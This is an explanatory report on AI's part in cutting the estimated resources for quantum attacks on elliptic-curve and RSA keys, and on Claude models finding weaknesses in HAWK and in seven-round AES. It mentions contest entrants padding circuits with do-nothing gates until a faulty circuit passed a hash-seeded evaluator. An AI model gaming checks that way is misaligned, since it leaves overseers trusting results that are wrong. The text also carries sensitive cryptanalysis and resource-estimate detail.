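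A circuit on four qubits A, B, C and D shows how this saves gates. It applies one CCZ gate to A, B and C and another to A, B and D. A CCZ gate, which differs from a Toffoli gate only by two Hadamard gates, reverses the sign of the state when its three qubits are all 1. The first CCZ takes seven T gates, on the parities A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C and A+B+C. The second takes seven more, with D in place of C, for a total of 14. The parities A, B and A+B appear in both sets. Two T gates on the same parity combine into a Clifford gate or cancel, so these three pairs are eliminated and eight T gates remain.

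A different set has only seven lists. Together, the two CCZ gates reverse the sign exactly when A and B are both 1 and C and D differ. A CNOT can therefore compute C+D first, and a single CCZ gate on A, B and C+D then reverses the sign in the same cases. AlphaTensor-Quantum found this kind of saving in one of its benchmark circuits. In another, with five qubits, it replaced four Toffoli gates with one.

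### How the program plays

The game starts with the signature tensor. On each move the program chooses a list and subtracts its table, and the game ends when every entry is zero. The program loses one point per move, so the best score corresponds to the fewest T gates. With 60 qubits there are more than 10¹⁸ possible moves, too many to try. A neural network therefore suggests moves and estimates the final score, and a tree search simulates 800 continuations before each move. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a network and search in a similar way. The network learns from its own games and from five million random tensors with known solutions.

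The program also has to account for what Ruiz and colleagues call gadgets, which are more efficient ways of building particular gates. If seven moves in a row form the pattern of a Toffoli gate, the program gets points back, so that it loses two points in total for the seven moves. It can then compare a long sequence that ends in a Toffoli gate with a shorter one that does not.

### Where it beat human designs and where it matched them

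Ruiz and colleagues tested AlphaTensor-Quantum on 35 small circuits, mostly for arithmetic. Earlier optimizers do not use gadgets, so the fair comparison is with AlphaTensor-Quantum's results without gadgets. On the 28 circuits small enough to process whole, it matched or beat every earlier method. It tied on 11, saved one to four T gates on 10, and made large savings on the other seven, all of which perform finite-field multiplication. Ruiz and colleagues had to split the remaining seven of the 35 circuits into pieces, and the program did worse than earlier methods on four of these circuits.

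The table gives costs in T gates, counting a Toffoli gate as two when gadgets are allowed.

| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit, gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-field multiplication, 4 bits | 47 | 39 | 32 | 18 |
| Finite-field multiplication, 10 bits | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| Ripple-carry adder, 6 bits | 37 | 37 | 22 | 12 |
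| Carry-lookahead adder, 10 bits (split) | 116 | 135 | 68 | 94 |
| Grover search circuit (split) | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

The multiplication results resemble a method that Anatoly Karatsuba published for ordinary computers in the 1960s. Multiplying a + bX by c + dX by the usual method takes four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba's method needs only ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), because subtracting the first two from the third leaves ad + bc. In a quantum circuit for these fields, a product of two bits takes a Toffoli gate, while additions need only CNOTs. Karatsuba's method reduces two-bit multiplication from four Toffoli gates to three and, applied twice, four-bit multiplication from 16 to 9. AlphaTensor-Quantum reached the same counts starting from circuits that used the usual method. For 10-bit multiplication, it reduced the count from 100 to 46.

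This result applies to fields with 2ᵐ elements, which some elliptic curves use. It does not carry over directly to the attacks in the published estimates. Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, uses arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime, where additions also need Toffoli gates because they involve carries.

AlphaTensor-Quantum only matched the best human design for the additions that dominate Shor's algorithm. A standard adder from 2004 takes about 2n Toffoli gates for n-bit numbers. In 2018, Gidney halved this by using measurements instead of Toffoli gates to erase intermediate results. AlphaTensor-Quantum started from the older adder, without Gidney's technique, and reached the same count in about eight hours. It also matched the best known circuits for several operations in quantum chemistry. These results are good evidence that the program can replace months of expert work, but they did not reduce the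 resources needed for an attack, because Gidney's adder was already available.

The *Reusability report* (2026) reproduced some of the key results and removed the need to retrain the program for each new circuit, using random circuits of five to eight qubits. Circuit size is still the main limit. Ruiz and colleagues split any benchmark circuit with more than 60 qubits into smaller ones, while a circuit for adding points on a 256-bit curve uses more than a thousand qubits.

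### From a fixed game to editing programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, avoids this size limit by working on programs instead of tensors. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. This method, called evolutionary program search, can be applied to the code that generates a circuit, so changing a few lines can alter a 256-bit operation throughout. The score can include qubits as well as gates. An edited program can generate a circuit that gives wrong answers, so correctness depends on the test, whereas every completed game in AlphaTensor-Quantum gives a circuit equivalent to the original.

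Related methods have already helped with quantum codes. The Oratomic team used OpenEvolve, an open-source program of the same kind, in its work on the 10,000-atom design. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* reports that a language model found the team's dense code. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) applies AI agents to circuit compilation.

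### An open contest on elliptic-curve point addition

The largest reported savings in attack arithmetic with AI agents come from a public contest to improve on Google's elliptic-curve circuits. The company Eigen Labs launched the contest in response to Google's decision in March 2026 to keep those circuits secret. About two months after the decision, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar resources, which he designed by combining ideas from Google's earlier papers, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Gidney (2026) describes both events in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*.

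*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome of a contest to design a circuit that adds two points on secp256k1. An attack performs this addition about 28 times, and these additions account for nearly all its Toffoli gates. The score was the number of logical qubits times the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. In eight weeks, more than a hundred participants produced over 400 accepted improvements, using agents based on GPT, Claude and other models.

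Division modulo a 256-bit prime uses most of the circuit's resources. An ordinary computer divides with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly compares two numbers, subtracts one from the other and halves the result. A quantum circuit works on a superposition of inputs that lead to different decisions, so it has to run a fixed number of steps and store the decisions in qubits. The best designs record these decisions once, then replay them on a second number to obtain the quotient.

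One way to save qubits was to pack this record more tightly. Each step has five possible outcomes and normally takes three qubits to store, so three steps take nine. But three steps together have only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible outcomes, and seven qubits are enough to store them because they can distinguish 128. A later entry eliminated the comparisons by always alternating between the two numbers when updating them. This made the record longer, which raised the number of qubits from 1,150 to 1,321, but it cut the number of Toffoli gates by 26%.

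| Point-addition circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product | Ready for table lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2026 | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, June 2026 | 1,462 | 2.06 million | 3.01 billion | Yes |
| Contest, starting circuit | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion | No |
| Contest, best on July 26 | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion | No |
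| The July 26 circuit, adapted | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion | Yes |
| Contest, later entry | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion | Not shown |
| Contest, fewest qubits on July 26 | 825 | 489 million | 404 billion | Not shown |

The 86% reduction from the starting circuit overstates the progress because that circuit was far behind the published designs. The July circuit's score is half of Google's, but the two circuits perform different tasks. An efficient attack looks up each point to be added in a table addressed by qubits, so the point is in superposition. The contest supplied the point as an ordinary number, which makes the addition easier. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the winning circuit to work with table lookups, and this version needs about a third fewer resources than Google's.

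Twenty-eight of these additions take 47 million Toffoli gates. At the speed Google assumes, they would run in about 12 minutes on a machine about the size of the one in Google's 23-minute estimate. The contest has thus roughly halved the attack's estimated run time. According to quantumzeitgeist, the company WarpSpeed claims to have used AI to find a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, and backs the claim with a zero-knowledge proof. The circuit's score would be about 5% better than the later contest entry's.

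AI agents did much of the implementation, testing and refinement, and occasionally found larger structural changes. People mostly chose the directions and decided when to abandon one. The record-and-replay method came from human researchers. Others had published its basic form earlier, but no agent in the contest applied it to elliptic curves until Schrottenloher had. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, because his paper appeared only days after the contest opened, when few people had joined.

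### Splitting the attack into shorter runs

In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used one of the contest's circuits to divide an attack on secp256k1 into many short runs, each of which reveals part of the key. Their baseline is a recent design that may need up to three attempts and has 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates. Their best version uses 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates.

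The largest run's product of qubits and Toffoli gates is 3.87 times smaller than the baseline's, but the total across all runs is 8.79 times larger. At Google's assumed speed, each run would take about three minutes and all of them about five hours. Operators could recalibrate between runs, so the qubits would have to stay stable for only a few minutes at a time. Guang and colleagues prove that, within their limits, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. The rest of the gain comes from more efficient arithmetic. For example, six symmetries of the curve make it possible to store one point instead of six.

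### How far the savings can be checked

AlphaTensor-Quantum's solutions can be checked exactly. Ruiz and colleagues recomputed the tensor from each solution and compared it with the original. For circuits with up to 20 T gates, they also used a theorem prover to confirm that no shorter set of lists exists. They checked the step from the circuit to the tensor less thoroughly, because their tool for proving two circuits equal was too slow for some larger circuits.

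A 256-bit point addition has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the contest's evaluator ran each circuit on a sample of 9,024. It checked that the sum was right, that all temporary qubits had returned to zero, and that no unwanted phase remained. An ordinary computer can run these tests because the contest allowed only gates that keep each test input from spreading into a large superposition.

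The evaluator derived the test inputs from a hash of the circuit, so entrants could not know them in advance. But entrants could change the hash by adding gates that do nothing, and repeat this until the circuit passed. On 100,000 independent inputs, the July winner failed in 0.192% of cases. A circuit with that failure rate passes about one test set in 34 million.

Over 28 additions, the chance of such a failure adds up to about 5%, which matters little if the attacker can repeat the run. Long and colleagues caution that this figure assumes the failure rate on single inputs also holds for superpositions. Guang and colleagues deal with the problem by randomizing the points, so that every addition has the same chance of failing whatever the key. They calculate a success probability of at least 99.45% for their whole attack, and an independent audit reproduced their resource totals and statistics.

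Gidney reports that Keegan Ryan found bugs in Google's public zero-knowledge proof code that could have let invalid circuits pass. The bugs have since been fixed.

Estimates of the resources needed for a full attack still depend on a model. The contest score leaves out how many gates can run in parallel, how data move around the machine and what resources error correction needs. Long and colleagues have not yet assembled their additions into a complete attack. Guang and colleagues simulated whole key recoveries, but they sampled each run's ideal result instead of simulating every quantum operation. Hardware assumptions can also outweigh the savings. At the reaction time that Google measured on Willow, the 12-minute attack would take about 75 minutes.

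## The 10,000-atom estimate of March 2026 and AI's part in it

More efficient circuits reduce the number of logical qubits and gates in an attack, but the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the error-correcting code. AI has contributed to a much larger reported reduction in physical qubits. In March 2026, Cain and colleagues at Oratomic and Caltech published a design for breaking elliptic-curve keys with about 10,000 atoms. Google's estimate for superconducting chips, published the same day, was just under 500,000 qubits. A language model had helped the Oratomic team find its codes and decoder. This is the most direct reported link between AI and a smaller code-breaking machine, although it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from AI.

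### Dense codes for movable atoms

In a neutral-atom computer, each qubit is a single uncharged atom held by a focused laser beam. Moving the beam moves the atom, so the computer can bring any two atoms together for an operation. On a superconducting chip, the qubits are fixed and usually connect only to their neighbors. Those connections are enough for the surface code, but quantum LDPC codes also need parity checks between distant qubits. A neutral-atom computer can perform these checks by moving the atoms, without extra wiring.

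Cain and colleagues chose a family called lifted-product codes, whose parity checks follow a pattern of shifts. Their medium-sized memory code starts from a table with 3 rows and 7 columns. Each of the 21 entries is a number from 0 to 74, which tells the machine how far to shift a line of 75 atoms, with those at one end moving around to the other. A fixed recipe turns the table into a full set of parity checks. With r rows, c columns and lines of ℓ atoms, the size of the code follows directly:

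data qubits = (r² + c²) × ℓ = (9 + 49) × 75 = 4,350

logical qubits ≥ (c − r)² × ℓ = 16 × 75 = 1,200

The team's code has 1,224 logical qubits, slightly more than the guaranteed minimum. The entries in the table hardly affect this number, but they determine how well the code protects against errors. Poor entries allow small combinations of errors to corrupt a logical qubit without triggering any check. There are about 10³⁹ ways to fill in the table, too many to try them all, and the language model helped search for good ones. The same search produced a smaller memory code, a larger one, and a code for the machine's processor.

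The medium memory code has a distance of at most 20, and the larger one at most 24, which is also the limit for any table with three rows. The team found no smaller undetectable error in at least 25,000 attempts for each code, but one could still exist. Simulations provide more direct evidence. Extrapolated to a physical error rate of 0.1%, they give at most about one failure in ten billion rounds for the whole medium block.

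The figure of three or four atoms per logical qubit in press reports includes only the data qubits. With the atoms that perform the parity checks, the medium memory needs 5,913 atoms, or 4.8 per logical qubit, and the smallest complete machine needs about 8 per logical qubit. The dense storage in Gidney's superconducting design needs 430 physical qubits per logical qubit.

### How the machine computes

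Packing many logical qubits into one block makes it harder to operate on just one or two of them. The design therefore keeps most logical qubits in memory and moves a few at a time into a smaller processor block. Its atoms fall into four zones:

| Zone | Purpose | Atoms, smallest design | Atoms, balanced design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stores 1,224 logical qubits | 5,913 | 5,913 |
| Processor | Holds 10 or 148 logical qubits during gates | 367 | 1,609 |
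| Resource | Makes magic states | 2,565 | 2,565 |
| Operation | Supplies extra atoms for logical measurements | 894 | 1,874 |
| Total | | 9,739 | 11,961 |

All operations between logical qubits use code surgery, a generalization of the lattice surgery that Lange and colleagues tested on an IBM chip. The machine moves extra atoms next to a block and temporarily adds parity checks that connect them to it. The combined results of these checks reveal one chosen relation among the logical qubits. After about 13 rounds of checks, the machine measures the extra atoms and removes them.

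A computation then repeats three steps:

1. The machine teleports a group of logical qubits from memory to the processor, which takes two logical measurements per qubit.
2. It performs Toffoli gates on them. Each gate consumes one magic state and takes about four measurements.
3. It teleports the qubits back to memory, with two more measurements each.

On a fixed chip, each different measurement could need its own wiring, and the number of possible measurements grows exponentially with the number of logical qubits in the processor. Atoms avoid this problem because the same ones can be rearranged for each measurement, so the operation zone needs only enough atoms for the largest measurement.

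The run time follows from these steps. An elliptic-curve attack in the balanced design averages 19 logical measurements per Toffoli gate, each taking 13.3 rounds of one millisecond:

90 million gates × 19 × 13.3 × 0.001 seconds ≈ 264 days

Most of that time is spent moving data. In a plain 256-bit addition, 20 of the 25 measurements per bit only move logical qubits between memory and processor. The smallest design fits only ten logical qubits in its processor, so it has to move them even more often. Table lookups make up about a tenth of its gates but take three-quarters of its run time.

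The figure of 19 depends on the mix of additions and lookups in the attack. Google kept its circuits secret, so Cain and colleagues assumed a mix based on older, published circuits. The open contest on point addition has since produced a circuit that would fit in the same memory and needs about 47 million Toffoli gates. At the same average time per gate, the attack would take about 140 days instead of 264.

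### Trading atoms for time

Breaking RSA-2048 takes about 70 times as many Toffoli gates as breaking an elliptic-curve key, and it also needs the larger memory code. The table combines the published estimates with run times calculated from the team's average time per gate.

| Target | Design | Atoms | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Smallest | 9,739 | About 900 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Balanced | 11,961 | 264 days |
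| 256-bit elliptic curve | Parallel | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| RSA-2048 | Smallest | 11,033 | More than 100 years |
| RSA-2048 | Balanced | 13,255 | About 27 years |
| RSA-2048 | Parallel | About 102,000 | 97 days |

So a machine with 10,000 atoms would not be a practical threat to RSA. Even for elliptic curves, a machine that takes months per key is useful only against keys that stay valuable for that long. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* contrasts such slow attacks on stored data with intercepting a Bitcoin transaction, which must succeed in about ten minutes and would need a faster type of machine.

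The slower designs add by passing carries from one bit to the next, as in addition by hand, so a 256-bit sum takes at least 256 steps in a row. The parallel designs save time with a carry-lookahead adder, which works out the carries in groups and needs about 32 layers of gates, but has to run many gates at once. The 10-day machine would perform up to 130 Toffoli gates simultaneously, and the 97-day machine up to 1,160.

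Cain and colleagues worked out these faster estimates in much less detail. They calculated the speedup for additions alone and applied it to the whole attack. They also relied on denser codes from their own unpublished work. Earlier researchers had constructed surgery methods for hundreds of measurements in parallel, but simulated the errors for only about ten at a time. The RSA machine could need between 98,000 and 130,000 atoms, depending on how many extra atoms surgery takes.

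Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, said in Physics World that the smallest design mostly assumes capabilities that leading laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the fast one needs future innovation.

### The authors' account of the AI search

Cain and colleagues mention AI briefly, in two technical appendices. They attribute the codes and the decoder to an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search" and refer readers to a forthcoming paper, *Atlas of atomic fault-tolerant quantum memory*. It had apparently not come out by late 2026, so nearly everything known about the search comes from interviews.

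The fullest account, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026), appeared in TIME a week after publication. It reports that the team's key algorithms initially performed about 1,000 times worse than the final versions. Robert Huang, who works on machine learning in the team, said the design would not have worked with that performance. He decided to try OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program that can use language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but did not expect it to find anything useful.

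The program tried thousands of ideas and, according to Huang, combined earlier scientific results in a new way. He believes that without it the team would have tried a few ideas, seen them fail and concluded that the design was impossible. The researchers then spent months checking the AI's output. Ostrovsky also reports that the draft did not mention AI, but the two appendices do, though only in passing.

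According to Quanta Magazine, Qian Xu, the team's expert on quantum LDPC codes, first narrowed the search by picking out a promising type of code, which Huang and his students then used a language model to refine.

AI helped design the decoder from the search but would play no part in running it, because the decoder, unlike AlphaQubit, contains no neural network. It runs five versions of belief propagation on each syndrome, each followed by a second stage that resolves the remaining ambiguity. One version uses the expected error probabilities, another processes them in random order, and the others assume rates 20% lower, 20% higher or slightly perturbed at random. The decoder then keeps the most likely correction that explains all the flags.

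Ostrovsky does not specify what Huang's thousandfold improvement measures. Cain and colleagues fitted the logical error rate of the processor code to the tenth power of the physical error rate. If the improvement refers to the logical error rate, the design would have needed qubits with roughly half the physical error rate to do without it. That makes Huang's claim that the design would otherwise have failed plausible.

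### How much credit belongs to AI

Dolev Bluvstein, Oratomic's chief executive, told TIME there was "no question" that AI had accelerated the work. His co-author John Preskill, a pioneer of quantum error correction, said people were still its main drivers, because they asked the right questions and guided the AI toward useful answers.

Both are consistent with where the parts of the design came from. The memory uses 61% of the atoms in the smallest machine, and its code came from the AI-assisted search. That machine's processor code, the basic methods of surgery and the recipe for distilling magic states came from an earlier paper. The counts of logical qubits and gates for elliptic curves came from Google.

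If the smallest machine also used its processor code for memory, storing ten logical qubits in every 367 atoms, the memory would need 123 blocks and about 45,000 atoms. The whole machine would need about 49,000 atoms, five times as many as with the new AI-assisted memory code. That difference is a rough upper limit on the reduction due to the new code. The true reduction is probably smaller, because researchers had already designed denser codes than the processor code by other means.

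One such code family appeared within weeks. *Towards Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Error Correction with Reconfigurable Atom Arrays* (2026) builds on a construction by Kasai that stores nearly one logical qubit for every two data qubits, with distances above 30 in blocks of about 9,000 qubits. These codes are denser than any memory code Oratomic's search produced, although density alone does not make a code easy to compute with. Mikhail Lukin of Harvard, who co-founded the neutral-atom company QuEra, told Quanta Magazine that Oratomic's projections were broadly in line with estimates by his group and others.

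Cain and colleagues credit movable atoms for much of the reduction. They compare their design with Pinnacle, which was published in February 2026 and also uses quantum LDPC codes, but in small blocks with mostly local connections. Pinnacle would need 1.1 million qubits and a year to break RSA-2048 if each round takes a millisecond. Cain and colleagues attribute their tenfold saving over such designs to long-range connections between atoms, which make large blocks practical. However, movable atoms do not guarantee a small machine. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a design that still needs half a million qubits for the same task.

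On this evidence, AI probably saved the team a lot of time and may have kept it from abandoning the approach, but it did not supply the central idea. Other groups were close to developing similar codes. Ostrovsky attributes a hundredfold reduction to the new algorithm, but that figure combines the effects of movable atoms, dense codes and the AI search.

Separating AI's contribution from the rest would require a published comparison, for example between OpenEvolve and an ordinary random search with the same computing time. Readers can check the codes, since the paper gives every entry of the tables, but they can't tell from a code whether a person or a program found it.

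The authors also have a financial interest in the result, because they all own shares in Oratomic. The company launched publicly on the day the paper appeared and aims to build a useful machine by the end of the decade (Oratomic, 2026). Dotson (2026) reports in *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+* that investors valued the company at $5.5 billion in October, up from $1.5 billion three months earlier. Several of the outside experts quoted about the design also have an interest, because they work for competitors.

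Open work by others makes the account more credible. IBM Research used OpenEvolve to find new bivariate bicycle codes, the family that includes the gross code. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) describes another such search and cites work from as early as 2019 on finding codes with reinforcement learning. Language models are evidently useful for problems like this, where a program can propose thousands of candidates and a simulator can score them.

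Neither Quanta Magazine nor Physics World credits AI with any part in the circuits in Google's elliptic-curve paper, nor does any first-hand account from Google. Huang told Ostrovsky that he had described his AI results to a friend at Google's quantum laboratory, and that a few months later the company advertised for a researcher to build AI-based "discovery pipelines." Google replied that it had been publishing research on AI for quantum error correction for years. The job advertisement shows an interest in such methods, but it is not evidence of how Google made its circuits.

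### The assumptions and the atom arrays of 2026

Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs the neutral-atom company Logiqal, told TIME that it is "very easy" to shrink a quantum computer by assuming better qubits. But the assumed error rates explain little of the difference between the 10,000-atom estimate and Google's. Google assumes a physical error rate of 0.1%, while Cain and colleagues need 0.093% with their larger memory code or 0.070% with the medium one.

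These thresholds follow from the length of the attack. A run of 264 days contains about 23 billion rounds. At an error rate of 0.1%, the medium memory would fail about once in ten billion rounds, so it would probably fail about twice during the run. The larger memory would fail at most about once in 100 billion rounds, so roughly 80% of runs would succeed. A machine of 13,255 atoms could therefore work reasonably well at the error rate Google assumes. The smallest machine runs more than three times as long, so it would need a lower error rate, near 0.06% by the tenth-power scaling.

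The objection applies more strongly to speed. Thompson told Quanta Magazine that the team had made aggressive assumptions about the machine's speed. In each one-millisecond round, the machine has to move atoms through about 20 layers of gates, read out the check atoms, decode the results and replace any lost atoms. Cain and colleagues put current readout times at around a millisecond, and their design reads the two kinds of parity check one after the other. With current readout, a round would take at least two milliseconds, and the 264-day attack would last well over 500 days. They cite an experiment that detected atoms in microseconds, but nobody has combined that speed with the rest of the design.

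The decoder may also be too slow. Hu and colleagues found a conventional decoder far too slow for a code with the same dimensions as the processor code, and the memory code is about four times larger. If a learned decoder like theirs provided the needed speed, the machine would depend on AI for its operation as well as its design.

Atom loss is a further difficulty. The simulations include faulty gates, preparation and measurement, but no separate errors for atoms that wait, move or escape from their traps. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) gives atom lifetimes of 10.5 and 15.6 seconds in different parts of a machine at Atom Computing. At the shorter lifetime, a 10,000-atom computer would lose about a thousand atoms per second, or one per round. Lost atoms are easier to correct than hidden errors because the machine can detect which atoms are missing, and Cain and colleagues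 expect this to help. The machine would still need a steady supply of replacement atoms for months.

Atom Computing has made the most relevant progress on that problem. In June 2026 it announced the first neutral-atom experiment with many rounds of error correction, and reported that errors fell as it used more qubits (Atom Computing, 2026). In a simpler test, with a code that protects against only one type of flip, the researchers ran up to 95 rounds and replaced lost atoms in every round. They added a half-second wait to each round so that the longest runs outlasted the atoms' lifetimes. This was good evidence that stored information can survive the loss of the atoms that carry it. But the 10-day attack takes 864 million rounds, about nine million times as many.

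Arrays such as Caltech's, with 6,100 atoms, are closer to the design in size than in how long they can run. The University of Maryland's *Developing a Fault Tolerant Quantum Computer* (2025) describes an experiment with 448 atoms that corrected errors below the threshold. Verdict's *Google expands quantum computing with neutral atom programme* reports that Google, which started its own neutral-atom program in March 2026, sees deep circuits with many rounds as the main challenge for atoms. Mark Saffman, chief scientist for quantum information at Infleqtion, asked for a demonstration of about a million rounds on 100 to 1,000 qubits. That would be a sensible next test because it would show whether an array can sustain the speed, atom replacement and error rates together.

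In Caltech's announcement, Xu said he hoped the work would change the view that the number of qubits is the main obstacle. If the design is sound, the harder problem is now keeping a moderate-sized machine running without interruption. AI-assisted code search does little to help with that, but automatic laser tuning of the kind QuEra tested could help directly.

### What the team chose to publish

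Members of the Oratomic team briefed US government officials before releasing the paper. Bluvstein would not tell Ostrovsky which agencies the team had spoken to. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas who was not involved, said the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would normally have a say in such a publication. Bluvstein said the experience was new to him because none of his earlier papers had seemed to have consequences for society.

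The team also considered which parts of its method it could responsibly publish. It released the tables for the new codes, the decoder settings and the number of atoms in each zone, which is enough for other experts to rebuild and test the memory. It left out the denser codes behind the 10-day estimate and how the AI search worked. It is unclear whether the team withheld these for security, for commercial reasons or because the follow-up paper was unfinished. According to Quanta Magazine, the claims were hard for outsiders to evaluate fully because the team was vague about the error-correction steps in its fastest designs.

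Google went further by withholding its circuits and publishing a zero-knowledge proof instead. Aaronson doubted that this would help much, since other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew that one existed. Hengyun Zhou, a physicist at MIT, made a similar point in Physics World, though he agreed that such results need responsible handling. Schrottenloher's circuits soon showed that they were right. Withholding the details of a code search probably delays other groups even less, because OpenEvolve is free to download and other searches have already been published.

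## Attacks on cryptographic schemes found by Claude models in 2026

An attacker needs a large quantum computer to make use of an AI-designed error-correcting code or circuit, but may need only an ordinary computer to exploit a flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme. In 2026, Claude models from the AI company Anthropic found a serious weakness in a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and improved the best attacks on shortened versions of several ciphers. They also found a quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on for their security.

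These attacks concern the schemes that will replace RSA and elliptic curves, and the ciphers that will stay in use beside them. If an ordinary computer could break one of these schemes or ciphers, data would be exposed no matter how late quantum computers arrive. None of the attacks breaks a system in use or makes RSA or elliptic curves easier to break.

### The symmetry in HAWK's lattice

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for more such schemes in 2022, and HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, found a much faster attack on it.

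The scheme hides how a lattice is oriented. Every lattice has many bases, which are sets of vectors that generate all its points. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the square grid of whole-number points in the plane, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). HAWK uses the whole-number grid in hundreds of dimensions. Its private key is a skewed basis like (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its public key contains only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. For this two-dimensional basis, the public key would consist of the squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the product 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which encodes the angle. Recovering the vectors from these three numbers is easy, but the same task in hundreds of dimensions, called the lattice isomorphism problem, is extremely hard.

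An automorphism is a symmetry of the lattice, such as a rotation or reflection that moves it onto itself. The square grid in the plane has eight. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from its algebraic structure and do not help an attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a less obvious symmetry would permit an attack. They had not settled whether such a symmetry was feasible to find, but Mythos found one.

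The symmetry greatly reduces the computation needed for lattice reduction, the standard attack on lattices. Lattice reduction works on blocks of basis vectors, and the computation required grows exponentially with block size. HAWK's designers confirmed that Mythos's method roughly halves the block size needed to recover a working private key. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, Anthropic estimates that the expected work falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The exponent falls by 41% at this size, so "half the key strength" is approximate.

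Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK does limited practical damage. The attack code breaks HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge, in a few hours, but the sizes proposed for real use remain out of reach. The attack also does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing, because Falcon depends on a different problem.

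Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its strength but remove most of its efficiency, which was its main advantage over other post-quantum signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition within days.

Green was more concerned that the attack needs no fundamentally new mathematics. It extends tools that specialists already had, and he thinks AI is especially suited to this kind of work. The attack is therefore less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for other schemes, because two years of public review missed something experts had the tools to find. Such failures also happen without AI. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's post-quantum program, lasted for years before human researchers found an attack that broke it in about an hour on a laptop.

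### Seven of the ten rounds of AES-128

The second July result concerns AES, one of the ciphers that the move to post-quantum cryptography leaves in place. No new public-key scheme could repair the damage from a practical attack on AES. AES-128 puts each block of data through ten rounds of substitution and mixing. Cryptographers also attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

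The attack that Mythos improved belongs to the meet-in-the-middle family, which saves time by using a very large table:

1. The attacker calculates in advance which patterns the middle rounds can produce, and stores them.
2. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many chosen inputs under the unknown key.
3. The attacker guesses the parts of the key used in the outer rounds, undoes those rounds and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. A match suggests that the guess was right.

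One stage of the best earlier attack also had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the pattern, which it named the Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256.

A simpler case shows how a fingerprint can do this. Suppose the unknown quantity is a constant added to every number in a sequence. The sequences (3, 7, 12) and (13, 17, 22) look different, but the gaps between neighboring numbers are 4 and 5 in both. An attacker who stores the gaps doesn't have to guess the constant.

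The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found other ways to save time that more than made up for this. The attack is now 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time. When the running time is written as a power of two, this lowers the exponent by only 8 to 10. The attack also still assumes that the attacker can obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts. Collecting them at a trillion per second would take more than a trillion years. The full cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

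### Human guidance and human checking

Each of the two results cost about $100,000 in model usage. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The person running the experiment knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

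The AES work needed more prompting. Claude ended the first runs by saying the cipher was too well studied to attack. A researcher then wrote that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and Claude rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. The researcher next proposed a version with seven rounds instead of six. Over the following three days, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, telling Claude to look for new attacks rather than simple ones, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for hard findings.

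These messages contain no cryptography, so the technical ideas came from the model. But the researcher chose the target and repeatedly kept Claude from settling for something easier. Anthropic describes the work as almost entirely autonomous, which is fair for the mathematics but less so for the persistence.

The model devised the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. In all, Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the claims and preparing the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because Mythos also wrote code that runs it from start to finish, so anyone can see whether it recovers a key.

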